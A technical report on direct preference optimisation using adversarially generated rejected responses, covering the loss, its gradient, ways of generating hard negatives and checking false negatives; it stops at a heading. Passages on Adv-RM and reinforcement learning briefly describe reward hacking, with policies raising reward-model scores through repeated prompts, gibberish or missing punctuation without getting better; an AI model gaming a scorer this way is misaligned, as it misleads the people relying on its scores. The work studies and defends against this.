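# Direct preference optimisation with adversarially generated rejected responses

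## The DPO loss and what an adversarial pair adds to it

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. Developers apply DPO once a model can already write and follow instructions, to make it more likely to give the answers that people or an automatic grader prefer.

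For most preference pairs, a model writes two responses and somebody judges which is better. Some recipes add adversarial pairs, in which a model deliberately writes a rejected response that is hard to tell from a good one. They train on both kinds at once, with a weight that sets how much each counts. This is meant to teach the model what makes an answer right instead of what makes it look right. It is unsettled whether this works, and whether it removes a bias the model has picked up or replaces it with a new one.

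### Where the loss comes from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older way to train a language model on preferences. Developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, to the preference pairs. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses while keeping it close to the model they started with. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the reward model is unnecessary.

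Their argument needs two models. The policy, written $\pi_\theta$, is the language model in training, with $\theta$ standing for its adjustable parameters. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the policy's starting point. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model, and a number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. That problem has an exact solution. For a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and a reward $r(x,y)$, the best policy is

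$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\,\big/\,Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which makes it expensive to estimate. It depends only on the prompt, though, and that rescues the method. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard account of how people make comparisons, the probability that someone prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the subtraction cancels $Z(x)$. Put the policy in place of $\pi^*$, take the negative logarithm of the probability, average over the data, and the result is the DPO loss:

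$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_\theta(y) = \beta\,\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner), $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over preference pairs. Each of the two terms inside $\sigma$ is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of policy to reference probability for one response. DPO treats this quantity, called the implicit reward and written $s_\theta$, as the response's score. The score is positive if training has made the response more probable and negative if training has made it less probable.

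The difference between the two log-ratios, before $\beta$ multiplies it, is the margin:

$$m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The margin $m$ measures how much training has widened the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses, relative to the reference model. The loss for a single pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$.

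### The gradient

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$. The reference model is frozen, so its terms in $m$ are constants and vanish on differentiation. For one pair, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

The bracket is the direction: toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ scales the pull of each pair, and it has a plain reading, namely the probability that the policy's own implicit rewards give to the wrong ordering. (The appendix to the DPO paper swaps chosen and rejected partway through this derivation. The main text has the signs right, and Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, restate it correctly.)

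With $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the factor is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ at a margin of 0. At a margin of 20 it is $\sigma(-2)$, about 0.12, so a pair that the policy has already learned to order has roughly a quarter of its initial weight in the gradient. At a margin of −20, where training has moved the pair the wrong way, the factor is $\sigma(2)$, about 0.88. A margin of 20 multiplies the odds between the two responses by nearly half a billion, but small changes per token can produce it because log-probabilities add up over a whole response. For example, a policy reaches it by making each token (word or piece of a word) in a 200-token chosen response about 10% more likely and leaving the rejected response's probability unchanged.

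These figures depend heavily on $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.5 for their summarisation experiments, and at that setting a margin of 20 gives a factor of about 0.00005, which effectively drops the pair from training.

The factor also keeps training stable. When the same researchers trained a model to raise the probability of chosen responses and lower that of rejected ones without this weighting, its summaries of forum posts became a single repeated word.

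Every pair starts at a margin of exactly 0 because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. On the first step, a subtle rejected response and a ridiculous one therefore get the same gradient factor, 0.5. DPO gives no extra weight to difficulty as such, and the factors differ only once some margins grow faster than others. The loss depends on the margin, which is a difference, so Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that it can fall through a drop in the rejected response's probability alone. The chosen response may even lose probability while the margin grows, an effect called likelihood displacement.

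### One prompt, several responses

Suppose the prompt is "A shop cuts the price of an £80 coat by 25 per cent, then raises the new price by 25 per cent. What does the coat cost now?" A good response is "A quarter of £80 is £20, so the sale price is £60. A quarter of £60 is £15, so the coat now costs £75."

Pairing that with "Coats are warm and come in many colours" gives a clean pair if the rejected response came from ordinary preference data and nobody made it to be difficult. "Clean" describes the pair's origin, not its quality. Ordinary data contain mislabelled pairs and pairs whose rejected response is very nearly right.

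We can also pair the good response with this one: "A quarter of £80 is £20, so the sale price is £60. The shop then adds the quarter back, another £20, so the coat now costs £80." The layout, the tone and most of the arithmetic match the good response. The only error is that the increase is calculated from the original price instead of the sale price. This is a hard negative, a rejected response that resembles a good one or to which the current model assigns a high probability. Those two conditions often occur together, but a generator can write a response that looks excellent to a reader and that the current model would almost never have produced.

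If developers had a model generate the £80 answer to serve as a hard negative, the pair is an adversarial pair. Developers can also find hard negatives among answers that a model generated without that aim. Lu, Zhu and Yu (2025), in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, sample many solutions to each maths problem from the model itself and pick out those that are confident, close to correct and structurally flawed. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, instead train a dedicated generator to produce well-formatted, coherent solutions that end in a wrong answer.

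Di and colleagues give a comparison much like the coat example, using scores from a reward model they trained. The correct solution gets +3.21, an obviously bad one −3.13, and the generator's wrong solution +3.34, slightly above the correct one. The same reward model ranks the correct solution higher in 98.89 per cent of ordinary correct-versus-incorrect pairs. The contrast is less surprising than it looks, because they trained the generator to score well with that reward model, and this is a single example.

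A false negative is a rejected response that is in fact correct or as good as the chosen one. For example, a model asked for a flawed solution may instead write a correct one, such as "Multiply £80 by 0.75 and then by 1.25, which gives £75." If a recipe labels this as rejected, nothing in the gradient formula can detect the mistake. Training will push down the probability of a correct answer, and will push harder if the policy still favours that answer and the margin turns negative. Recipes therefore need some check on the label. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), which is about extracting matching and conflicting statements from pairs of narratives, never uses a model's correct predictions directly as rejected responses.

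Researchers began adding deliberately bad responses a little before they became interested in subtle ones. *Adversarial DPO* (2024) uses a special control token to make a dialogue model write toxic replies, then trains the model toward the chosen replies and away from both the ordinary rejected replies and the toxic ones. The toxic replies share the model's usual style because the same parameters produce them, but they were meant to be harmful rather than subtle.

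Two related lines of work use the word "adversarial" differently. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, train an attacker to rewrite the prompt, leaving both responses unchanged. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, defend against an attacker who swaps the chosen and rejected labels. In this report, an adversarial pair has a new rejected response but keeps the original prompt and, except in the case of false negatives, a correct label.

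### Mixing the two kinds of pair

Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$ be the DPO loss averaged over clean pairs and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ the same loss averaged over adversarial pairs. The mixed objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

with a mixture weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary DPO. At $\lambda = 1$ the model trains on adversarial pairs alone, and the recipe of Di and colleagues sits at that end, since their generator supplies the rejected responses for the DPO stage.

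The form comes from image classification. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) gives the same weighted sum for clean and adversarial images (images with small changes computed to raise the classifier's loss) and credits it to Goodfellow and colleagues (2015). The analogy is only partial, even though the formulas match. An image attack keeps the label fixed and searches for the worst change to the input within a strict size limit. An adversarial pair instead changes one of the two outputs, and no comparable limit guarantees that the label remains correct.

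Results from image classification also support keeping the clean term. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reports that training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images worked better than training on adversarial images alone, and that the mixture helps maintain accuracy on clean images. A DPO model trained only on adversarial pairs might learn to spot misapplied percentages very well but get no practice at the broader preferences (tone, relevance, safety) that ordinary pairs express.

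Combining both kinds of pair in one dataset implicitly sets $\lambda$. If a batch has 24 clean pairs and 8 adversarial ones, all counted equally, $\lambda$ is 0.25; counting each adversarial pair three times raises it to 0.5. But $\lambda$ alone doesn't determine how much each kind of pair moves the model, because every pair is also weighted by its own factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, if the clean pairs have a margin of 20 and the adversarial pairs a margin of −20, the adversarial pairs hold 88 per cent of the combined weight. Methods for setting $\lambda$ have to account for these weights shifting as the margins change.

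### Why anyone makes the rejected responses harder

DPO rewards any change that widens the margin. If all rejected responses resembled "Coats are warm and come in many colours", a policy could reduce its loss by favouring responses that contain numbers, without learning how percentages work. Numbers would then be a spurious feature, a property that correlates with the label but doesn't make a response better. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that preference optimisation can learn such correlations. The £80 answer closes off this shortcut because it has as many numbers as the good answer and is about the same length. The two answers differ in the core feature, which is whether the second percentage is applied to the new price.

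*More is Less* (2025) offers fairly direct evidence that easy pairs cause trouble. It compares two ways of building safety data. One takes chosen responses from GPT-4o, a stronger model, and rejected responses from the model in training. The other takes both from the model in training and uses a reward model to rank them. In some of the datasets, a simple linear classifier could very easily tell chosen from rejected responses, and models trained on those datasets appeared to learn style rather than safety. Where the responses were only moderately separable, the loss fell more gradually and safety training generalised better. The classifier shows that a simple cue was available, and it is reasonable to infer that the models relied on it, but this was not shown directly, and the two datasets also differ in ways other than how easy they are.

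The same finding raises a problem for adversarial pairs. In the recipe of Di and colleagues, the two sides again come from different sources, with the model in training writing the chosen responses and a separate generator writing the rejected ones. A generator may overuse certain phrases or tend to put its error in the last step, and a policy could learn to avoid those patterns without getting any better at percentages. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) addresses this risk for search systems. It describes a training penalty meant to suppress shortcuts that depend on whether a text was machine-generated, and it varies the planted errors so that no single pattern identifies them. Because that work is on retrieval, it shows only that the danger is plausible for DPO.

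Whether the mixture makes a better model is therefore a separate question from whether it reduces the model's reliance on surface cues. Di and colleagues report an average gain of 2.03 per cent on seven benchmarks for a seven-billion-parameter model already trained with reinforcement learning. Pan and colleagues held the chosen responses fixed, varied the quality of the rejected ones, and saw little change in performance. A benchmark average cannot show whether the reliance on surface cues goes away or changes form, since a model can stop relying on one cue, start relying on another and get the same score.

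## How hard rejected responses are generated and checked

A good rejected response must be wrong but look right. It is hard to meet both requirements, because a model that reasons well enough to write a convincing solution will usually reach the correct answer. Developers use four main methods to get around this problem: they damage a correct answer or use a weaker model's attempt, train a generator to write wrong responses, train an adversary against a scorer, or plant one chosen flaw in an otherwise good response. All four methods sometimes produce correct responses, so the output has to be checked.

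### Damaging a correct answer, or borrowing a weaker model's

The easiest source to start from is a dataset of worked solutions. Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024), in *PORT*, used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with 7,473 training examples of four or five steps each. They built pairs from single steps instead of whole solutions. The prompt is the problem plus the correct steps so far, and the chosen response is the next correct step. To make the rejected response, they changed only the digits in that step, replacing each with a random one and trying again if nothing had changed. They dropped steps without digits. In the coat problem, "A quarter of £60 is £15" might become "A quarter of £38 is £91".

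Instead of only corrupting digits at random, Lahlou and colleagues also had a smaller, weaker model write the next step. Its mistakes are more like those that models really make, but it may well get an easy step right. A variant of DPO designed for unreliable labels did not help, so they corrupted the digits in the weak model's steps as well.

They tested this on Falcon2-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model. The table gives its percentage accuracy on GSM8K, AQuA's algebra questions and the science questions of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). Every DPO run started from the model in the second row.

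| Source of rejected steps | GSM8K | AQuA | ARC (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: base model | 54.66 | 31.50 | 76.11 |
| None: fine-tuned on correct steps | 55.43 | 30.71 | 75.60 |
| Corrupted digits | 58.91 | 35.04 | 76.02 |
| Corrupted digits, three per correct step | 59.29 | 33.07 | 76.79 |
| Gemma-2B | 53.68 | 29.92 | 75.94 |
| Gemma-2B, three per correct step | 51.40 | 35.04 | 76.45 |
| Llama-7B | 56.10 | 30.71 | 77.05 |
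| Llama-7B, three per correct step | 54.51 | 29.58 | 76.19 |
| Falcon2-11B after DPO on corrupted digits | 55.65 | 33.46 | 76.28 |
| Llama-7B and corrupted digits together | 56.55 | 32.68 | 77.47 |
| The same combination, three times as many | 56.48 | 30.31 | 77.70 |

Only digit corruption gives a clear gain on GSM8K, about 3.5 points over the fine-tuned model. Differences in the other columns are mostly noise, since AQuA has only 254 test questions, so its scores have a standard error of about 3 points, and the ARC scores all lie within about 2 points of each other. Tripling the weak models' steps lowered GSM8K accuracy both times, and with Gemma-2B's steps it fell to three points below the base model's. This is possibly because a weak model's steps differ from the dataset's in style as well as arithmetic, which gives DPO an easier cue to learn, but these experiments can't rule out other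 explanations.

Digit corruption almost never produces a false negative, but the results are often absurd. A model that seldom makes arithmetic mistakes has little to learn from "A quarter of £38 is £91". Digit corruption also never produces the mistake of taking the second percentage from the wrong price.

Yang, Li and Wang (2026), in *DIARC*, went further and damaged the rule behind the answer. Their task is ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark unrelated to the science questions above despite the shared initials. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns each input into its output, and applies the rule to a new grid. The chosen response is the correct output grid. They made rejected grids at three levels:

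- **The grid itself.** A set of 28 mechanical changes shifts the picture by 10 or 30 per cent, thins or thickens objects, erases small ones or scatters noise over 5 per cent of the cells.
- **Recurring pieces of rules.** Each puzzle comes with a short program that solves it. The researchers found fragments that recur across many programs, wrote a reversal for each, and ran the altered programs.
- **The rule of one puzzle.** GPT-5.4 rewrites the puzzle's program into something as close as possible to its opposite, or into a neighbouring rule if no clean opposite exists.

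A grid made by an altered program follows a consistent but wrong rule, so it has no stray cells or misaligned shapes that would show it is incorrect.

More carefully constructed rejected responses did not consistently work better. On the 400 puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, where one puzzle is worth 0.25 points, Llama-3.2-3B scored 59.38 after ordinary fine-tuning. Local noise and pixel swaps raised its score to 61.50, reversed fragments to 60.25, and GPT-5.4's rewrites to 60.12 at best. The order changed for Minitron-8B, which gained 1.13 points from reversed fragments and 0.13 from random noise. Qwen3-4B gained 0.75 points from GPT-5.4's rewrites and the same from thinning and thickening shapes.

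Yang and colleagues report an average gain of 2.48 points over three models and six benchmarks. The average uses the best score that any construction reached for each model and benchmark, so part of the gain may come from this selection. When the models answered ARC-AGI-1 puzzles directly, DPO added a quarter of a point for two of them and nothing for Qwen3-4B. The gains were larger once the researchers added further training at test time, reranking and a search over candidate answers.

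GPT-5.4's rewrites were also repetitive, which is easy to miss when looking at pairs one at a time. The model kept using a few kinds of edit, such as extracting an outline or a bounding box. Accuracy rose with 100 rewritten puzzles, fell for all three models with 200, and recovered with 400. Yang and colleagues attribute the dip to those few edits dominating a small set. The dip was two to four puzzles per model, so it could be chance, but the repetition is real and would matter in any recipe that has one model write all the errors.

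### Training a generator to be wrong

Di and colleagues reverse the training that normally pushes a capable model toward right answers. They start from a seven-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a set of maths problems with known answers. For each problem the generator writes eight solutions, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO makes the solutions that score above the group's average more probable. The score is

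$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.5\,r_{\text{rm}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{cot}} & \text{valid format, wrong answer} \\ 0.5\,r_{\text{cot}} & \text{valid format, right answer} \\ -1 & \text{invalid format} \end{cases}$$

where $r_{\text{rm}}$ is a reward model's score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $r_{\text{cot}}$ is a language model's rating of how relevant, consistent and readable the reasoning is, on the same scale. A wrong answer therefore earns between 1 and 2 and a right answer at most 0.5. In the coat problem, a polished argument for £80 could earn nearly 2, the correct £75 at most 0.5, and a solution that never states a price would get −1.

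The format condition is needed because a generator can easily produce a wrong response by leaving out the answer. A solution must put its final answer in the expected position, and a judge model must confirm that the solution contains real derivations. The reward model's score is rounded to one of eleven values so that the generator cannot gain from tiny score improvements unrelated to quality.

When Di and colleagues applied DPO directly to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the full reward raised its average on five maths benchmarks from 33.28 to 34.53. When they removed the format condition from the reward, the average fell to 31.54. It was 32.32 without the reward model and 32.34 without the rounding, so all three averages were below the model's score before DPO.

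The evidence that the finished generator is convincing comes from comparing the reward model's scores for correct solutions, the generator's wrong solutions, and wrong solutions found by ordinary sampling. The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average amount by which one set of scores would have to move to match another. The distance from the correct solutions was 1.12 for the generator's wrong solutions and 3.70 for the sampled ones. The comparison is partly circular because the generator trained against this same reward model. The distance would also be small if the generator had learned to exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

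An automatic annotator classified the mistakes by type. Ordinary wrong solutions mostly contained logical errors, such as a false premise or a faulty inference, whereas the generator's solutions mostly contained errors of knowledge, such as a misstated theorem, fact or definition in otherwise coherent reasoning. In the coat problem, an equivalent error would be "A rise of 25 per cent cancels a cut of 25 per cent, so the price returns to £80." Such errors are harder to spot, but a policy that trains on the generator's output practises mostly on this one family of mistakes.

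The benchmark gains are smaller than the 2.03 per cent average improvement over reinforcement learning reported in the abstract. That figure does not follow from the paper's results table, which also miscalculates the averages by dividing the sum of seven scores by eight. Dividing by seven gives improvements of 0.5 points for the seven-billion-parameter model, 0.6 for a three-billion-parameter one and 0.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains are also uneven. The seven-billion-parameter model rose from 85.67 to 90.44 on ARC's science questions but fell from 39.90 to 36.36 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

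A better test of the generator uses DPO throughout and changes only the source of the rejected responses. In this test, training with the generator's responses scored 1.2, 5.0 and 0.9 points higher than training with ordinary wrong answers on the same three models. DPO with ordinary wrong answers made all three models worse than they were before DPO, so a good part of the generator's advantage comes from avoiding this damage.

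### Training an adversary against a scorer

A generator can also aim at one particular scorer's mistakes. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, call their method Adv-RM. They train an adversary to write responses that a target reward model $R_1$ scores highly and a different reward model $R_2$ scores very low. Its reward is

$$r_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - k\,R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

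Here $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to an ordinary model's responses to the same prompt, $C$ is a constant large enough to make the second case always worse, and $k$ is between 8 and 12. $k$ is large because two reward models can disagree about how good a good response is, with one scoring it as good and the other as superb. Weighting $R_2$ heavily pushes the adversary toward responses that $R_2$ scores as bad. In a simulated setting, where a strong reward model stood in for human preferences, 93 per cent of attacks succeeded under a strict criterion. The success rate was 16 per cent with equal weights for the two reward models, and zero without the threshold $T(x)$.

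A filter then keeps only responses that $R_1$ scores above $T(x)$ and whose disagreement is at least 1.96 standard deviations above that of ordinary responses. The cut-off must be this high because mild disagreement barely predicts quality. In the simulation, Bukharin and colleagues found that the correlation between disagreement and true quality was −0.05 among ordinary responses and −0.70 among the adversary's.

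Each surviving response becomes the rejected side of a pair, and the chosen side is an ordinary response with an above-average score. The researchers add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack again. They stopped after two rounds, when the attack no longer worked. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final language model worse, and they suspect this is because the adversary's responses are all rather similar.

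In these attacks, one leading reward model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. No reader would mistake these for good answers, whereas Di and colleagues want errors that both a reward model and a person would miss.

Hardening the reward model mostly makes later training more stable. When the researchers trained language models by reinforcement learning against the hardened reward model, quality kept improving for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking set in, where scores rise but the models don't get better. Peak quality in the simulation improved only slightly, and accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 83.29 to 83.99 per cent. The whole procedure takes about three times as much computing time as the usual pipeline. These results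 show that such pairs can fix weaknesses in a reward model. DPO has no separate reward model, so the results leave open how training directly on the pairs would affect a policy.

Adv-RM keeps the scorer fixed while the adversary trains. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains both. A process reward model (PRM) judges each step of a solution instead of the whole. The generator rewrites a correct step, and the PRM classifies the new step as correct or incorrect. The PRM gets +1 for a right classification and −1 for a wrong one. The generator gets +1 if the step is wrong and the PRM accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the PRM catches it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The two models take turns training, with five updates each. Half of the solution steps used to train the PRM are genuine, and the other half come from current and past versions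 of the generator, so that the PRM doesn't forget how to catch earlier errors.

The errors grow subtler over training. In a problem about a die whose faces change after the first roll, the generator at first miscounted the odd numbers and later misread the rule for changing the faces. By step 3,000, it calculated the chance of each outcome correctly but gave them equal weight in the average, although one case was twice as likely as the other.

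Juneja and colleagues used the trained process reward model to guide other models through maths problems. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over the strongest rival, and 5.3 on a set of engineering entrance questions. Simple averages of the figures in their results table give smaller gains of about 2.3 and 3.1 points. The process reward model still missed one kind of error, where a solution applies a theorem without checking that its conditions hold. They suspect that the generator struggled to produce such errors, so the process reward model would have had little chance to learn them. Any adversarial method has this limit, since training covers only the mistakes that the adversary finds.

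### Planting one named flaw

Developers can also choose the mistake themselves. They start from a correct response and a description of a flaw, such as "take the second percentage from the original price", and have a model rewrite the response with that flaw and no other change. For the coat problem, this should produce the £80 answer. The flaw can instead be a bias, such as needless flattery, in which case the facts stay correct.

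*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* uses a version of this as a fallback. Rejected responses for its extraction task normally come from a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When that model produces nothing suitable, the researchers generate a response with the wrong content but about the same length and structure as the correct one. This matching matters when the answers are lists, because a weak model's list may simply be shorter, and DPO could then train the model to prefer longer lists.

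Matching length was not enough to make DPO work well there. In three of the four models, DPO scored lower than the best prompting method at finding conflicting statements. Qwen3-8B, for instance, scored 22.72 with prompting and 18.62 with DPO, while ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers raised its score to 50.82. The researchers suggest that two lists may differ in only a few items, which gives DPO a weak signal about what to fix. Most of the comparison mixes a small model's mistakes with synthetic ones, so it does not show how the length-matched responses would have done alone.

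Keeping the length fixed does not vary the errors. If every planted flaw were a missing item, a policy could score well by listing more items. The same problem arises when GPT-5.4 makes the same few edits to puzzle rules, and *When Hard Negatives Hurt* varies its planted errors to avoid it. When developers name the flaws they want, they can at least count how often they asked for each one and ask for others.

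Juneja and colleagues limit how much a rewritten step may differ from the original. It must be between half and twice as long. Its meaning must be close to the original's but not identical, scoring between 0.5 and 0.9 on a standard similarity measure. The edit distance, which counts changed characters, must not exceed 35 per cent. These limits look reasonable, but the averaging error in the die problem shares so little wording with the correct step printed beside it that it is hard to see how it met them.

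Edits typically fail because changing one part of a response affects other parts. Suppose a model changes the sale price of the coat to £65 but leaves the next sentence as "A quarter of £60 is £15". The response contradicts itself, and a policy can learn to reject contradictions without learning anything about percentages. If the model changes every later line to fit, the chosen and rejected responses differ in many places, and nobody can say which difference the policy will learn from DPO.

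### Catching rejected responses that are right

False negatives arise differently in each method. A weak model can solve the step correctly, a generator can return to the right answer, and an adversary can find a good response that only the second reward model scores low. An edit can also be a mere paraphrase. For example, changing "a quarter of £60" to "25 per cent of £60" alters the text but leaves the answer right.

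Using correct solutions as rejected responses can greatly reduce accuracy. When Di and colleagues removed the requirement that the generator's answers be wrong, DPO on its output cut the maths average from 33.28 to 26.99, by far the worst result of any version they tried. They do not report how many correct solutions got in, so the experiment does not show how much accuracy a given number of these false negatives would lose. It does suggest that easy negatives can be better than hard ones that nobody has checked.

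Where a problem has one known answer, comparing answers is the best defence. It catches the correct £75 solution whatever its reasoning looks like. But the answer key may be wrong, or the program may fail to read an answer written in an unusual form, and the list of error types that Di and colleagues use has a category for each. The check is weaker for chosen responses, because a solution can reach the right number by bad reasoning. A recipe that keeps every solution with a correct final answer will then train the policy toward that reasoning.

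Single steps and open-ended answers have no answer key to compare with. Juneja and colleagues check a rewritten step against the original by using algebra, trying numbers, and looking for illegal operations and mismatched units. Some of these tests give no verdict when a step cannot be written as a formula. Comparing a step with a single reference can also mark a valid alternative as an error, such as multiplying £80 by 0.75 and 1.25 instead of working out each change in turn.

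The remaining option is to check the responses with a judge. The reward model of Di and colleagues ordered 98.89 per cent of ordinary pairs correctly, but only 81.37 per cent of the pairs they built from another maths benchmark. GPT-4.1 ordered 72.67 per cent of those pairs correctly. The wrong answers in them occurred naturally, and answers designed to mislead should be even harder to judge.

Bukharin and colleagues had people and language models judge whether the same kinds of attack had succeeded. For attacks on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, human annotators confirmed success in 83 per cent of cases, whereas Llama 405B confirmed it in 24 per cent. For another target, an older attack that swaps words for synonyms succeeded in 20 per cent of cases according to people and 56 per cent according to DeepSeek-R1. Language-model judges therefore miss real flaws and also report flaws where people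 see none. The second mistake lets false negatives into the training data, because a response with a few synonyms swapped is often as good as the original.

The risk grows with difficulty for two reasons. To separate them, suppose a generator writes 1,000 candidates, 100 of which are actually correct.

1. With easy material, a judge classifies 95 per cent of both kinds correctly. It wrongly passes 5 of the correct responses as flawed and keeps 855 of the 900 flawed ones, so 0.6 per cent of the rejected responses are false negatives.
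2. With harder material, the judge is right 80 per cent of the time. It passes 20 correct responses and 720 flawed ones, and the share rises to 2.7 per cent.
3. Now the developers also keep only candidates that a reward model scores highly. Suppose 80 of the correct responses clear that bar and only 180 of the flawed ones. After the same judge, 16 correct and 144 flawed responses remain, and the share is 10 per cent.

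The second reason is selection. Any filter for plausibility will concentrate the false negatives, because responses that are actually correct are the most likely to pass it. A stricter judge does not solve this by itself, because developers who keep only the responses it confidently labels wrong also discard the subtle errors that they built the generator to find.

Human audits can measure how bad the problem is if they are large enough. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, three annotators checked 5,388 automatically produced labels from 120 pairs of texts. Their agreement with the labels ranged from 83.2 to 96.2 per cent and was lowest for conflicting statements, the relation on which DPO did worst. These labels were the correct answers, which serve as chosen responses, so even the chosen responses may be unreliable for that relation. Bukharin and colleagues had people judge 50 samples per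 method. If an audit of 50 rejected responses finds no false negatives, the true rate could still be about 6 per cent. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent takes a sample of roughly 300 with no false negatives.

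## What hard negatives do to the gradient

On the first step, the scale $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is 0.5 for every pair. It multiplies the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability minus the gradient of the rejected response's, and only this difference varies between obvious and subtle pairs. The more alike the two responses are, the more their gradients cancel.

Both answers to the coat problem open with "A quarter of £80 is £20, so the sale price is £60." A language model predicts each token from the text before it, so it gives this sentence the same probability in both responses, and the gradients cancel exactly. The policy therefore learns only from the words that follow, where the mistake is. But this signal can fade before the policy has learned to rank the good answer above the bad one. It can also lower the probability of both answers, or do little except lower the probability of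 the bad one.

### Early satisfaction

The margin is $m = \Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}$, where $\Delta_\theta$ and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ are the log-probability gaps between the chosen and rejected responses under the policy and the reference model.

Suppose the reference model favours the £80 answer, with a gap of −30, and training has narrowed the policy's gap to −5. The margin is then 25, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the scale is $\sigma(-2.5)$, or 0.08. The pair has lost 85 per cent of its initial weight, even though the policy is still about 150 times as likely to write the £80 answer as the £75 one.

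Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction. In one sense DPO is working as designed, because it is derived from an objective that keeps the policy close to the reference model, and a modest reward difference need not overturn a strong initial preference. But users get responses from the policy alone, which still gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one.

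Reference models often give the rejected response a higher log-probability than the chosen one, which makes the reference gap negative. Yuan and colleagues measured this gap on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of about 61,000 pairs. Even the best of their three reference models, which had already been through preference training, favoured the rejected response in about 45 per cent of pairs. Some of this probably reflects length, since every extra token lowers a response's total log-probability. Negative gaps should be especially common in adversarial pairs when the generator writes mistakes that the policy would make itself. The gap is usually positive when the rejected response looks good to a reader but the policy would hardly ever write it.

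HyPO fixes this by replacing $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ with $\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ref}})$. In the example, the reference gap becomes 0 and the scale rises from 0.08 to $\sigma(0.5)$, or 0.62. At the first step, when the policy's gap is still −30, the scale is $\sigma(3)$, or 0.95, instead of 0.5. HyPO therefore gives extra weight to pairs that the reference model ranks incorrectly, and is identical to DPO on pairs that it ranks correctly.

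In a comparison that changed only this term, the policy gave the chosen response the higher probability in 60.4 per cent of held-out pairs, compared with 55.9 per cent under DPO. The abstract reports an average relative improvement of 41.2 per cent over DPO, but that figure also depends on a stronger reference model and a constant of 10 subtracted from the margin. The ablation separates the effects of these changes on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which a judge model compares responses with GPT-4 Turbo's. Averaged over two Llama-3 models and two versions of the win rate, plain DPO scored 32.1, clipping alone 36.8, and all three changes together 41.0, so clipping alone accounts for about half of the gain.

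HyPO's clipped gap is riskier when labels are wrong. If the reference model rightly favours a false negative, DPO's gradient scale shrinks as training proceeds, which limits how hard training pushes against that response. HyPO removes this limit, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may amplify label noise. Adversarial pairs therefore need a low rate of false negatives before HyPO is applied to them.

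### Likelihood displacement

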